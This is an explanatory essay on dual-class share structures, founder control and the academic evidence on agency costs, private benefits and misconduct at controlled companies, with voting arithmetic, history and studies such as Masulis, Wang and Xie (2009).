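# Dual-class shares, founder control and the evidence on misconduct at controlled companies

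## How super-voting shares separate control from ownership

Dual-class shares are two or more classes of common stock in one company that carry different numbers of votes per share. Usually the public buys shares with one vote each, while founders or other insiders hold super-voting shares with ten. Both classes have the same claim on profits. A founder can therefore sell most of a company to investors and still decide who runs it, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta. Investors, stock exchanges and scholars have argued over the practice for about a century. The argument covers possible losses to other shareholders, leaders whom nobody can remove, and fraud and other breaches of the law. People often treat these as a single complaint, but evidence for one may do little to support another.

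### What a share carries

An ordinary share gives its holder a vote and a stake in the company. The stake consists of cash-flow rights, which are a percentage of any dividends and of the price if somebody buys the whole business. Many large US companies incorporate in Delaware, so Delaware law supplies the standard rules on voting. Under § 211 of the Delaware Code, *Meetings of stockholders*, and the sections that follow it, each share has one vote unless the company's charter provides otherwise, and this exception is what allows dual-class shares.

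Shareholders use their votes mainly to elect directors, normally once a year. The candidates with the most votes win, and every share counts towards every seat. Someone with 51% of the votes can therefore fill the whole board, unless the charter contains terms that protect minority shareholders. Under § 141 of the Delaware Code, *Board of directors*, holders of a majority of the votes can also remove directors between elections, with or without cause. If the board is staggered, meaning that its members' terms end in different years, shareholders need cause by default.

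Shareholders normally cannot dismiss a chief executive directly, because hiring and dismissing officers is the board's job. In *Gorman v. Salamone*, a 2015 case that the law firm Hodgson Russ describes, a Delaware court struck down a bylaw that let shareholders remove officers themselves. Shareholders who want a new chief executive must persuade the directors or replace them. That is slow at a company with thousands of small owners, but an activist fund can campaign for it and a hostile bidder can buy enough shares to do it. When the chief executive holds most of the votes, neither method works. The directors can still legally dismiss the chief executive, who can then vote them out and install a board that reverses the decision.

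A controller is a person or group with enough votes to decide director elections and most other shareholder matters. A majority of the votes guarantees control, but a smaller share can be enough when the other holders are scattered. A speaker on the podcast The Voice of Corporate Governance put effective control at around 30%. Stock exchanges use a more precise threshold. Nasdaq defines a controlled company as one in which a single person, group or company holds more than 50% of the votes for directors, according to a rule filing published by the SEC (2009), the US market regulator. Such a company does not need a majority of independent directors on its board or the usual independent pay committee, according to Perkins Coie's *Public Company Handbook*. In August 2026, both Nasdaq and the New York Stock Exchange still exempted controlled companies from some board rules, according to Weil's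 *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026).

### The arithmetic of control

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, give the example of a company with 1,000 shares. A controller holds 91 shares with ten votes each, and the public holds the other 909 with one vote each. The controller therefore has 910 votes to the public's 909 and can win every election with 9.1% of the equity.

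Suppose a controller owns a fraction *a* of the equity, all in shares with *k* votes each, and everyone else owns shares with one vote each. The controller then holds *ka* / (*ka* + 1 − *a*) of the votes, which is a majority when *a* exceeds 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, that threshold is one-eleventh of the equity.

| Votes per super-voting share | Equity that gives half the votes |
|---|---|
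| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 33.3% |
| 5 | 16.7% |
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 20 | 4.8% |
| 50 | 2.0% |
| 100 | 1.0% |

US exchanges do not limit how many votes a super-voting share can carry relative to an ordinary share. The usual ratio is ten to one, but Lyft and Pinterest listed with twenty to one. Renaissance Capital, a firm that follows new listings, names two software companies with fifty to one and an energy company with a hundred to one.

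The formula assumes that the controller owns all the super-voting shares. Early investors and employees often own some too, and then the controller needs more shares to keep a majority of the votes. If a company again has 1,000 shares, of which 200 carry ten votes each and the rest carry one, there are 2,800 votes in total. The controller then needs 141 of the super-voting shares, or 14.1% of the equity, for a majority. Super-voting shares commonly convert to one-vote shares when their owner sells them. If the other insiders sell their 59, the total falls to 2,269 votes, and the controller's share of the votes rises from just over 50% to 62% without buying any more shares.

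Non-voting stock further reduces the stake needed for control. Suppose the company in the first example gives every shareholder two new non-voting shares for each share already held. The controller now has 91 super-voting and 182 non-voting shares. Selling all 182 leaves the controller with 91 of the company's 3,000 shares, or 3% of the equity, and the same 910 votes as before. In *Top IPO, Weak Governance*, Bebchuk and Kastiel later described this manoeuvre as open to Elon Musk at SpaceX. Google's founders planned a version with one non-voting share for each existing share. In Google's *2011 Founders' Letter*, they said that paying employees in stock would otherwise erode the dual-class structure. Facebook proposed a similar plan in 2016. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that it would have cut the stake Zuckerberg needed for a majority of votes from 12.8% to about 4.3%. Facebook dropped the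 plan the next year in the face of a shareholder suit.

Some charters guarantee controlling holders a fixed share of the votes or board seats, rather than a set number of votes per share. Ford's gives the Ford family 40% of the votes however little it owns, and by early 2015 the family owned 1.78%. At the New York Times Company, the controlling family elects 70% of the directors with less than 11% of the equity. The AI developer Anthropic goes further. Its October 2026 listing documents describe a single founders' share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters and no economic rights (Lichtenberg 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

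Researchers often measure the gap between power and ownership by the wedge, which is a controller's percentage of votes minus their percentage of cash-flow rights. *Disclose Votes by Share Class at Meta*, a page from the international investor network PRI, gives Zuckerberg 61% of Meta's votes and roughly 13% of its equity, a wedge of about 48 percentage points. The effect was visible at Meta's 2026 annual meeting, where a shareholder proposal on the dual-class structure failed with 26.5% of the votes, according to the newsletter report *Meta AGM Results*. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against it, at least two-thirds of the other votes cast were in favour.

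The wedge, the gap between a controller's share of the votes and share of the equity, is an imperfect guide to how little the controller has at stake. If the controller's shares carry ten votes each and all others carry one, the wedge is widest, at about 52 percentage points, when the controller owns 24% of the equity. A controller who sells down to 9.1% has a narrower wedge, 41 points, but bears much less of any loss.

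### Costs, entrenchment and misconduct

Agency costs are the value a company loses because those who run it do not bear the full cost of their decisions. One source is private benefits of control, which are gains that go to the controller alone, such as excess pay, a favourable contract for another of the controller's businesses, status, or the chance to pursue a personal aim with company money. Entrenchment is a leader's protection from removal regardless of performance or conduct. A long tenure does not prove entrenchment, since shareholders may want a good leader to stay.

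Most agency costs come from legal conduct. Sumner Redstone controlled the media company Viacom with a small minority of its equity and remained in control in his nineties, when, as Bebchuk and Kastiel recall, he reportedly could not speak, stand or write clearly. Keeping control at that age was legal, but shareholders could reasonably worry about what his condition would cost them.

A founder who owns the building the company rents, charges it double the market rent and hides the ownership from the directors is self-dealing in breach of duty. That is misconduct, as are fraud, material misstatement and other violations of law. The size of the loss does not determine whether something is misconduct, and a fraud may cost shareholders less than a bad acquisition. If the founder had disclosed everything, and a committee of disinterested directors with power to refuse the lease had approved it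 in good faith and with due care, Delaware law would generally shield the founder from a claim for damages, even if the rent turned out to be too high. A study can therefore find large agency costs at dual-class companies without finding any misconduct.

A sunset provision is a charter term that ends unequal voting after a set time, say ten years from listing, or after a set event, such as a fall in the founder's stake. How much it limits the founder's control depends on the trigger. The games company Zynga listed with seventy votes for each of its founder's shares and a sunset that would take effect once the two super-voting classes had less than 10% of the votes. Bebchuk and Kastiel, who called the clause "a fig leaf", calculated that the founder could sell down to 0.15% of the equity without triggering it.

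### From the 1926 ban to Google

Unequal votes first became a public controversy in the United States in the 1920s, when companies such as the carmaker Dodge Brothers sold non-voting stock to the public while insiders kept control. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2023), in *Dual Class Stock*, recount how the Harvard professor William Ripley attacked the practice and President Calvin Coolidge voiced concern. In 1926 the New York Stock Exchange adopted a one-share, one-vote rule and barred dual-class listings for the next sixty years. Rival exchanges allowed them, so family firms and newspapers that wanted both public money and family control listed there instead. The New York Times Company, for example, went public in 1967 and traded on the American Stock Exchange until 1997.

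In the 1980s, hostile bidders were buying companies over the objections of their managers, and managers saw that a bidder could not win control by buying shares that carried few votes. General Motors and then others issued low-vote stock. The New York Stock Exchange feared that companies would leave for its competitors, so it moved to drop its ban on companies with unequal voting rights. The SEC adopted Rule 19c-4 to stop existing companies from cutting their shareholders' votes, but a federal appeals court struck the rule down.

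Most of the cases in dispute then were recapitalisations, in which a company switched to dual-class shares after investors had bought shares with equal votes. Someone who buys at a dual-class company's initial public offering (IPO), by contrast, can read the charter beforehand and offer a lower price. Many of the older studies examined recapitalisations, so this difference affects how to read them.

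Dual-class shares remained uncommon until Google listed in 2004 with ten votes for each insider share. In Google's *Founders' IPO Letter*, Larry Page and Sergey Brin argued that dual-class ownership had let the New York Times and the Washington Post concentrate on serious news through weak quarters, and that it would let Google make long-term bets in the same way. They stated openly that they and their chief executive would have 37.6% of the votes, that all executives and directors together would have 61.4%, and that new investors would have "little ability to influence" strategy. They also conceded that academic studies disagreed about the effect on share prices. The offering was a great success, and other technology founders copied the structure, including Facebook's in 2012. In 2017 Snap, the owner of Snapchat, sold shares with no votes to the public.

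### How common the structure has become

In *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms*, Adams and Ferreira (2026) report that about 10% of US listings had unequal votes in 2000 and about 35% did in 2025. SpaceX's June 2026 listing, the largest on record, also had unequal votes. Musk has about 42% of the cash-flow rights and more than 80% of the votes. In Adams and Ferreira's main sample of 3,290 companies, dual-class companies made up 26% of listings between 2013 and 2025 by number but 48% by market value, so the structure is more common among larger companies. A founder was chief executive at 47% of the dual-class companies when they listed, compared with 38% of the others.

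The share of companies listing with unequal votes rose most steeply among venture-backed technology companies, from 5% in 2000–2012 to 39% in 2013–2025. Over the later period, however, 34% of companies without venture backing listed with unequal votes, against 19% of all venture-backed companies, a group that includes many biotechnology firms with equal votes. Founder-led technology giants are more typical of the recent growth, and of the money involved, than of dual-class companies in general.

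Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, reports a higher figure for 2025. *Initial Public Offerings* (Ritter, 2026) lists 37 dual-class companies among that year's 90 IPOs, or 41%, including 15 of the 31 technology companies. In 2000, 25 of 380 IPOs were dual-class, or 6.6%.

Adams and Ferreira began with Ritter's database, but the two sets of figures cover different companies. Ritter leaves out banks, property trusts, foreign companies' depositary receipts and SPACs, which are cash shells that list before looking for a business to buy. Adams and Ferreira also leave out SPACs, but keep the operating businesses that reach the market by merging with one. They exclude "Up-C" companies as well, in which the earlier owners keep their stake in a partnership beneath the listed company and usually have a separate class of voting stock in the company itself. Excluding these probably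 explains much of why their figure is lower. Ritter counted only 90 companies, so the gap of six percentage points amounts to five or six listings. A single year's figure can also be misleading; Ritter's for 2024 was 22%.

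## Why control with a small stake may harm or help a company

Critics of dual-class shares start from the fact that a controller with a small stake gets a small part of the company's gains and bears a small part of its losses. Defenders answer that founders pay for any harm when they sell shares to the public, or that secure control lets founders finish valuable work that investors would have stopped.

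### The controller's arithmetic

Suppose a controller can make a decision that brings the controller a private benefit *B* and costs all shareholders together *L*. It might be the transfer of a promising opportunity to a company that the controller owns outright. A controller with a fraction α of the equity keeps all of *B* but bears only α*L* of the loss. The decision pays for the controller whenever *B* − α*L* is above zero, which is the same as

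*L* < *B*/α

Bebchuk and Kastiel applied this inequality to SpaceX. A sole owner, with α equal to 1, would refuse any decision that costs more than it brings in. A controller with a smaller stake would accept some such decisions, and the range widens as the stake shrinks. The limits for a benefit of $100 million are as follows.

| Controller's stake | Largest loss the controller would accept | Part of it that falls on other shareholders |
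|---|---|---|
| 100% | $100 million | none |
| 40% | $250 million | $150 million |
| 20% | $500 million | $400 million |
| 9% | $1.1 billion | $1.0 billion |
| 2% | $5 billion | $4.9 billion |

For a private benefit of $100 million, a controller who sells down from 40% to 30% will accept another $83 million of company losses, while one who goes from 10% to 5% will accept another $1 billion. When Snap listed in 2017, its two founders owned about 18% each, and Bebchuk and Kastiel calculated that they could sell until they had 2.8% between them and still keep control. If they acted together for a joint benefit of $100 million, selling down that far would raise the company loss they would accept from about $280 million to about $3.6 billion.

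The inequality does not include votes, so it also applies to a hired chief executive, who faces an even stronger temptation with 1% of the shares. As Goshen and Hamdani (2016) point out in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, founders of dual-class companies normally own more of the equity than the chief executives of widely held companies do. But shareholders or a hostile bidder can remove the hired executive. The agency argument against dual-class shares therefore depends on the founder having both a small stake and protection from removal.

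The same arithmetic applies to staying in office. A controller with 9% who values the position at $100 million would keep it even if a successor would make the company $1.1 billion more valuable, because the controller's share of that gain would be only $99 million. Bebchuk and Kastiel, writing about SpaceX when Elon Musk was 54, ask whether he will still be the best person to run it at 84, and whether an heir would be. A controller may also fail to notice their own decline and so never consider whether to leave.

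The inequality describes a temptation but doesn't measure how often controllers have the chance to act on it. It also omits legal penalties. If the decision carries an expected penalty *P* (the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of incurring it), the tolerable loss becomes (*B* − *P*)/α. An expected penalty of $60 million would cut that loss from $250 million to $100 million at a 40% stake, and from $1.1 billion to $444 million at 9%. An expected penalty larger than the benefit removes the temptation at any stake.

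A large stake also deters waste better than it deters theft. If a controller takes $100 million from the company, *B* and *L* are equal. The controller gains $60 million with a 40% stake and $91 million with a 9% stake, so both have a reason to do it. If the same $100 million benefit costs the company $500 million, the 40% owner loses $100 million overall, while the 9% owner still gains $55 million.

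### Whether founders pay through the IPO price

The economists Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the classic reply in 1976. Buyers who expect a founder to take private benefits will pay less for the shares, so the founder bears the cost at the sale. For example, a founder who owns a whole company might be able to list it with unequal votes that bring $100 million in private benefits but reduce the value of the shares by $200 million. The founder would lose the full $200 million, partly through the lower price of the shares sold and partly on the shares kept, and would do better to list with equal votes. On this view, a founder chooses dual-class shares only when they are worth more than they cost. The legal scholar Daniel Fischel, quoted in the R Street Institute's *The Demonization of Dual Class Shares*, concluded that selling limited-vote stock at an IPO "can never harm investors",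 since they pay less for it.

Few founders still own the whole company when it lists, and Bebchuk and Kastiel based their counterexample on this. Musk owned about 40% of SpaceX before its IPO. With the same figures, a 40% owner would gain $100 million and bear $80 million of the $200 million loss, so they would choose unequal votes. The remaining $120 million falls on the other pre-IPO owners, such as early investors and employees. The new buyers lose nothing if they judge the price correctly, but the pre-IPO owners as a group are $100 million worse off. The earlier inequality applies here with the founder's stake before the listing as α, and the $200 million loss is below the limit of $250 million.

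The early owners might avoid this outcome by paying the founder to list with equal votes. They would gain from such a deal at any price between $20 million and $120 million, and an investor with a contractual right to block the listing could insist on it. The counterexample is therefore most convincing where the founder already dominates before the IPO, as Musk did with about 80% of SpaceX's votes.

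The pricing argument also assumes that buyers can foresee how the structure will develop. Snap's offering documents did not disclose how much of their stake the founders could sell while keeping control. Bebchuk and Kastiel could work this out only by closely analysing the terms. Buyers must also guess whether a controller will later issue non-voting shares and sell them. In a recapitalisation, investors already own their shares, and there may be no new sale in which the founder would pay for the structure through a lower price.

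Even perfect pricing would only determine who bears the expected cost. After the sale, the controller faces the same temptation with each new decision, so the waste still happens even though the buyers were compensated for it in advance.

Smart, Thirumalai and Zutter (2008), in *What's in a vote?*, found that dual-class companies sold at lower prices relative to their fundamentals than single-class companies, both at the IPO and for at least five years afterwards. This fits the idea that founders pay for control by accepting a lower share price. But Bebchuk and Kastiel would also expect buyers to mark the shares down, so the discount does not show that founders chose well. The kinds of companies that choose the structure do not give a clear answer either. Field and Lowry (2022), in *Bucking the Trend*, found it concentrated among founder-led companies, which might be protecting private benefits.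 It was also popular in carve-outs, in which a parent company sells part of a subsidiary to the public. The parent usually holds the high-vote shares in a carve-out, and it may have good operating reasons to keep the subsidiary out of a rival's hands.

### A vision that investors cannot check

The arguments so far treat control mainly as a way to take private benefits. Goshen and Hamdani think many founders want it so they can pursue a strategy that they sincerely believe will earn more than the market return but cannot prove to others. They may have only experience and conviction to point to, or explaining the idea may reveal it to competitors and destroy its value. Goshen and Hamdani call this belief an idiosyncratic vision. If the strategy succeeds, all shareholders gain in proportion to their shares, so the founder does not need private benefits to profit from it.

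When a product is late, investors cannot easily tell whether the founder has met a temporary obstacle, is incompetent, or knows the project has failed and wants to keep spending their money. A contract cannot solve this problem, because nobody can list every possible setback in advance or prove to a court what caused each one. Investors therefore protect themselves by keeping the power to dismiss the founder or close the business.

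Henry Ford twice clashed with investors who controlled his company. At the first, the Detroit Automobile Company, they wanted to sell cars at once, while Ford wanted to perfect the design, and they shut the firm down. At the second, the Henry Ford Company, they replaced him with Henry Leland, who renamed it Cadillac and successfully produced the car Ford had designed. Ford insisted on control of the third, the Ford Motor Company. Goshen and Hamdani use this history to show how much founders will value control after such an experience. They do not claim that founders are always right, and Cadillac's success suggests that the investors were not simply foolish. They also cite Google's founders, who defended their voting structure with the example of Android, which took three years to ship on its first handset and another three to reach critical mass.

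This is a good argument for control, but a weaker one for control with a small stake. Goshen and Hamdani consider agency costs high at dual-class companies. They argue that a founder who holds a majority of ordinary one-vote shares has as much freedom to pursue a vision as a dual-class founder and far more money at risk, which reassures investors. They want the law to preserve that link between control and equity. They see dual-class shares as useful when the company needs more capital than the founder can match.

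A founder's vision can also be hard to tell from self-dealing. Goshen and Hamdani imagine a founder who owns 60% of one company and all of another, and who believes that only the second makes a component that the first needs. Buying the component could be essential to the first company's product, or it could be a way to take money from its minority shareholders. A court can review the deal, or shareholders can vote on it, but either may block a good one. Goshen and Hamdani would therefore tolerate some self-dealing to leave founders free to manage. Even a founder who takes no private benefit can spend billions on a mistaken idea, and a larger stake makes the founder more careful but does not improve the idea.

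Chemmanur and Jiao (2012), in *Dual class IPOs*, formally modelled part of this argument. An incumbent, who may or may not be talented, chooses between a project that shows results quickly and a more valuable one that looks less successful at first. Outsiders know only the incumbent's reputation. If all shares carry equal votes, disappointing early news may lead them to elect a rival, so even a talented incumbent may choose the less valuable project. Super-voting shares remove the threat of being voted out, but they also let an untalented incumbent stop trying. In Adams and Ferreira's summary, incumbents with strong reputations choose dual-class shares in industries where slow projects are worth most.

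Raising money can create a similar conflict. Selling ordinary voting shares to fund a project dilutes the controller's votes, so a controller who fears losing power may turn down a good project. Selling low-vote shares raises the money without that dilution. Banerjee and Masulis (2017) therefore argue that dual-class shares can solve agency conflicts as well as result from them.

### A founder who works harder because nobody can dismiss them

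Kim, Levit and Michaely (2026), in *The Dynamic Trade-Off of Dual-Class Shares*, combine the harms and benefits of founder control in one model. It starts from a hold-up problem, in which one side makes an investment that it cannot take back and the other side can then change the terms. The founder's effort at the start permanently raises the company's cash flow. Over time, the founder also becomes more entrenched and diverts a growing part of that cash flow. Diversion includes taking money, avoiding work that would help shareholders, and pursuing unprofitable projects that the founder enjoys.

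If all shares carry equal votes, shareholders have a reason to dismiss the founder as soon as the founder's effort is complete, because they can keep its results and end the founder's diversion of company resources. A founder who expects this makes less effort. Shareholders might do better by promising to let the founder stay, but they cannot bind themselves to keep the promise. Dual-class shares make it binding by giving the founder enough votes to block a dismissal.

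In an example with invented numbers, a founder keeps 20% of the shares and values each diverted dollar at 60 cents. With secure control, the founder expects to divert an average of 12.5% of the company's cash flow over its life, with later years weighted less. An extra dollar of cash flow is then worth 25 cents to the founder, 17.5 cents through the shares and 7.5 cents through diversion. With equal votes and the prospect of dismissal, it is worth 20 cents. In the model, effort rises in proportion to this reward, so the dual-class company produces 25% more cash.

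At first there is almost no diversion, and outside shareholders are better off than they would be with equal votes. Once diversion passes 20% of cash flow, it exceeds the extra cash. If it reaches 30%, outside shareholders receive an eighth less than shareholders in the equal-vote company. The share price falls behind before dividends do, because buyers anticipate the later diversion. Kim and colleagues prove that an early premium gives way to a discount when the founder cares enough about private benefits and the eventual rate of diversion is neither very low nor very high. Their data on US companies fit this pattern, showing an early gain in value that later fades.

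The model also bears on the pricing argument. Buyers in it foresee the diversion and pay less for the shares the founder sells. The founder still sometimes chooses dual-class shares when they lower the share price, because other owners bear part of the cost while the founder gets all of the private benefit. If the fraction of each diverted dollar that benefits the founder is larger than the fraction of the company they owned before the sale, they always choose dual-class shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel's SpaceX example meets that condition, since a 40% owner gains 50 cents from each dollar of loss.

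Kim and colleagues cautiously conclude that a sunset provision with an early expiry date reduces the private benefits a founder can expect, and therefore the founder's initial effort. This follows from the model's assumptions, some of which are strong: the founder makes an effort only once, a replacement manager adds nothing, and diversion grows with time. Shareholders of a real company with equal votes may keep a founder whose future work they still need, which would make the hold-up problem milder.

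### How a smaller stake can ease a change of leader

All these accounts assume that super-voting shares protect their holder. Ferreira, Ornelas and Turner (2013) reach a less obvious result in *Unbundling Ownership and Control*. They consider a company with an incumbent controller and one possible replacement, each of whom knows their own ability but not the other's. The company does best if the more able person runs it.

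Suppose the incumbent owns 30% of the equity and the rival owns 70%, and the company is worth $100 million under the incumbent but would be worth $140 million under the rival. If control can pass without a sale of shares, the incumbent's stake rises from $30 million to $42 million when the rival takes over. Neither has a reason to exaggerate their ability, because a weaker manager who won control would reduce the value of their own shares. They can therefore compare abilities honestly and let the better one run the company.

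If control comes only with a block of shares, the incumbent and a rival who wants control must agree on a price for the block. The incumbent knows more about what the company is worth under its present management and can hold out for more. The rival knows more about their own plans and has reason to understate what those plans are worth. The more shares must be sold, the more each side can gain by misleading the other, and a deal that would benefit both may collapse. Agreement is easier when the controller has few shares to sell.

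Ferreira and colleagues accept that a controller may need some minimum stake to behave well. In that case, control can pass without a sale of shares only if the incumbent and the successor both already own that much. Otherwise some shares must change hands, and the best arrangement pays the incumbent partly in shares, so that the incumbent keeps an interest in the successor's performance. In their worked example, where ability is spread evenly between zero and one and the required stake is 30%, an efficient transfer is possible if the incumbent starts with no more than about 89% of the equity. That ceiling drops to about 79% if the required stake is 50%, and no starting stake works if the required stake is above two-thirds.

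Other models reach similar conclusions for companies with many small shareholders. *Separating Ownership and Information* (Voss and Kulms, 2022) finds that efficient trade in corporate control requires some separation of ownership from control. Adams and Ferreira describe a model by At, Burkart and Lee in which non-voting shares help a good bidder win control without overpaying for the whole company. The same shares can help a bad bidder buy control cheaply and run the company down. Older theory favoured one share, one vote because a bidder who has to buy more of the company bears more of the damage.

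The example of the willing incumbent leaves out the private benefits of control, which can reverse the result. Suppose the incumbent would lose $5 million in pay and status by leaving office. An incumbent with 30% of the equity would gain $12 million on the shares and still hand over control, but one with 9% would gain only $3.6 million and would stay. A small stake therefore makes a transfer easier when the private benefits are small, but harder when they are large.

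Ferreira and colleagues limit their claim to negotiated transfers in closely held companies and warn against using it to predict hostile bids or proxy fights. Founders of many listed dual-class companies also cannot simply sell control to a successor, because the shares lose their extra votes when sold.

### What each account predicts

These theories lead to different expectations about pay, value and tenure.

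| Account | Pay and other private benefits | Company value | Tenure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small stakes weaken incentives | Rise as the controller's stake falls | Lower, especially at very small stakes | Long, even after lasting failure |
| Founders pay at the IPO | May be high, but buyers pay less in advance | Founders choose unequal votes only where the total gain exceeds the cost | No clear prediction |
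| Control protects a vision | No excess needed | Higher where good projects are slow to show results | Founder survives early setbacks |
| Secure control prevents hold-up | Grow as the company ages | Higher at first, lower later | Founder stays |
| Separation eases transfers | Must be small for the result to hold | Higher, because better leaders take over | Can be shorter where the parties negotiate |

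Some findings would fit more than one account. If founders with super-voting shares keep their jobs after bad years, that fits both the agency argument and the argument from vision. The company's later performance is more informative, because protecting a founder's vision should sometimes lead to recovery, while entrenchment should sometimes lead to further decline. High pay would count against Goshen and Hamdani's view that the founder gains only through the shares, but Kim and colleagues treat private benefits as part of what motivates the founder to work. A premium that fades with age would not prove that dual-class shares cause the fading, because founders who become entrenched slowly might be more likely to choose them. Kim and colleagues show that, in that case, dual-class founders should make less effort and divert less than founders of equal-vote companies, whereas if the shares cause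 the pattern, they should make more effort and divert more.

None of these models includes fraud, but their logic suggests that super-voting control could go with more self-dealing and less accounting fraud in the same companies. If directors who owe their seats to the controller ask fewer questions, the expected penalty for self-dealing falls, so secure control should make it more tempting. An executive may misstate results to hide a bad year from people who could end their career, but a founder whom nobody can dismiss has less reason to do so. In Chemmanur and Jiao's model, that security frees the incumbent from having to look successful early. A founder who plans to sell shares, or to pay for acquisitions with them, still gains from an inflated price.

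## Pay, acquisitions, cash and the price of a vote: evidence that controllers take private benefits

If a small stake weakens a controller's incentives, private benefits should grow as the stake shrinks. This is hard to test because controllers have good reason to hide what they take. Dyck and Zingales (2002) argue in *Private Benefits of Control* that a controller can usually keep only what outsiders cannot prove in court, since shareholders would claim the rest. Researchers have therefore looked for signs of private benefits in decisions companies disclose, such as pay and acquisitions, and in the prices investors pay for votes and control.

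### Four tests on US companies

*Agency Problems at Dual-Class Companies* (Masulis, Wang and Xie, 2009) is the main study of company decisions. It starts from a list of US dual-class companies that Paul Gompers, Joy Ishii and Andrew Metrick compiled, and its largest sample covers 503 companies between 1995 and 2003. On average, all officers and directors together held 67% of the votes and 39% of the cash-flow rights.

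The published results use the ratio of insiders' percentage of the votes to their percentage of the cash-flow rights, so insiders with 60% of the votes and 30% of the equity have a ratio of 2. Using the wedge instead gave very similar results. The ratio averaged 2.2 in the sample, with a median of 1.7. For comparison, Elon Musk's own ratio at SpaceX is about 1.9 and Mark Zuckerberg's at Meta is about 4.7.

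| Outcome | Observations | Effect of a one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio | Effect of moving from the lower to the upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of cash | 2,440 company-years | 8 cents lower | 4 cents lower |
| Chief executive's annual pay | 791 company-years | $1.05 million higher | $0.81 million higher |
| Buyer's share return around an acquisition | 410 acquisitions | 1.04 percentage points lower | 0.97 points lower |
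| Value to shareholders of an extra dollar of capital spending | 1,164 company-years | 27 cents lower | about 20 cents lower |

Masulis and colleagues report the effects in the third column. Those in the last column come from applying their coefficients to the quartiles of the ratio; for capital spending, the quartiles are from the cash sample. The last column better reflects the difference between two ordinary dual-class companies, because a few companies with extreme ratios inflate the standard deviation, which in the cash sample is twice the distance between the quartiles.

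A dollar of cash should add about a dollar to a company's market value, or less if investors expect managers to waste some of it. Masulis and colleagues compared each year's unexpected change in cash with the return on the low-vote shares, allowing for industry returns, earnings, debt and other factors. They estimated that investors valued an extra dollar at roughly 70 cents at an otherwise average company, and that a one-standard-deviation rise in the ratio lowered this value by another 8 cents. This is the weakest of the four results. It is statistically significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5% level, and it measures what investors expected managers to do with the money, not what they did. Cash may also build up at companies that have run out of good projects. If those companies tend to have high ratios, investors would value the cash less even if nobody misused it.

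The pay test covers 150 larger companies, where the average chief executive received $3.5 million a year and the median one $1.7 million. An extra $1.05 million is a large difference by comparison, and it remained after allowing for company size, performance, risk and the executive's time in office. The link was stronger where the chief executive belonged to the controlling group, which is consistent with controllers using their power to raise their own pay. Weaker oversight may contribute, since *Corporate governance and firm value at dual class firms* reports that pay committees are less independent at dual-class companies. *Shareholder Democracy and the Challenge of Dual Class Share Structures* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2025), which examines votes on pay and other resolutions at 2024 annual meetings, found that outside shareholders supported management less where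 insiders held extra votes. But the pay figures include stock grants, and boards may give more stock to executives who own little of it, to strengthen their incentives.

Masulis and colleagues measured the return on the buyer's low-vote shares from two days before an acquisition was announced to two days after, relative to the market. The average deal raised the share price by 1.4%. At a company one standard deviation above the average ratio, the gain would be about 0.3%, and the chance of a fall would be about six percentage points higher. Insiders with high ratios also seemed less willing to drop a deal that investors disliked. Among the quarter of deals with the worst reception, the predicted chance of withdrawal was 9.3% for buyers with the lowest ratios and 0.6% for those with the highest. The sample included only 24 withdrawn deals, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

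The capital spending test uses years in which a company raised its spending by at least 5%. An extra dollar of spending usually increased shareholder value, but by less where insiders had more votes relative to their equity. The estimated gain was 58 cents where insiders' share of the votes was twice their share of the equity, and zero where it was about five times. Masulis and colleagues take this, like the acquisition results, as a sign of empire building, in which managers expand a company for their own satisfaction or status.

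The results of both investment tests could also reflect founders with the kind of vision that Goshen and Hamdani describe, who would press on with projects and deals that the market dislikes. The tests record the market's judgement within days of a deal or within a year of the spending, which is too soon to show whether the market was right.

### Small stakes, extra votes or family control

Adams and Ferreira (2007) stress in *One Share, One Vote* that cause and effect are hard to separate throughout this literature because owners choose their voting structure. A founder who cares a great deal about private benefits might both insist on super-voting shares and take high pay. The high pay would then result more from the founder's aims than from the shares.

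Masulis and colleagues tried to address the problem in several ways. Managers who planned to take more from the company might first have sold shares to avoid bearing the cost, which would raise the ratio. But the ratio hardly moved from one year to the next, and using its value from a company's first year in the sample gave similar results. The associations also remained after they allowed for past profitability, as a rough measure of managers' competence, and after they added a similar single-class company to the sample for each dual-class one. They accept that some unmeasured factor could still explain the results.

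In their 2026 review, Adams and Ferreira make the more specific criticism that the 2009 tests never include votes and equity as separate variables. A high ratio of votes to equity can come from many votes or from little equity, so the extra votes may have had no effect of their own.

In one of their 2009 checks, Masulis and colleagues repeated the tests at companies where insiders held at least half the votes, and all four associations became stronger. Insiders' votes in that group can range only from 50% to 100%, while their equity stakes can differ by a much larger factor, so most of the variation in the ratio probably comes from equity. This fits the arithmetic of the controller's temptation, which does not involve votes. On this reading, a founder with super-voting shares who also owns, say, 45% of the equity would be little cause for worry.

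The companies in these tests also differ from the founder-led technology companies that dominate recent listings. In Gompers, Ishii and Metrick's data, the best predictor of dual-class shares was a person's name in the company's name, followed by being in the media industry. Anderson, Ottolenghi and colleagues (2025) found that families controlled 89% of dual-class companies in the Russell 3000, an index of large and small US companies. Comparing dual-class companies with all others therefore largely means comparing family companies with the rest. Even among new listings between 1988 and 2017, Field and Lowry counted only about a third of dual-class companies as founder firms, according to Adams and Ferreira.

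None of the four tests gives a separate result for founder-led technology companies. Masulis and colleagues repeated the capital spending test without high-tech companies and those listed for less than five years. The result held, so it did not depend on young technology companies, but the test does not show whether it applies to them.

### Later evidence on company decisions

Adams and Ferreira found that few studies of dual-class companies look beyond valuation, so the 2009 results have had less follow-up than their influence might suggest. The most useful later test is in *Shareholder Litigation and Private Benefits of Control* (Yang, Ahmad and Radic, 2024). Between 1989 and 2005, 23 US states made it harder for shareholders to bring derivative suits, in which they sue on the company's behalf, usually against its directors or controller. Yang, Ahmad and Radic compared companies incorporated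 in those states with companies elsewhere, before and after each change. A single company has little influence over when its state changes the law, so the comparison is less affected by founders choosing their own voting structure.

After the changes, investors valued corporate cash less, chief executives received more cash pay, and companies invested less efficiently. All three effects were larger at dual-class companies. This supports the 2009 findings on cash, pay and investment, and it fits the idea that an expected legal penalty limits what a controller will take. It also means that how much controllers take depends on the law as well as the share structure.

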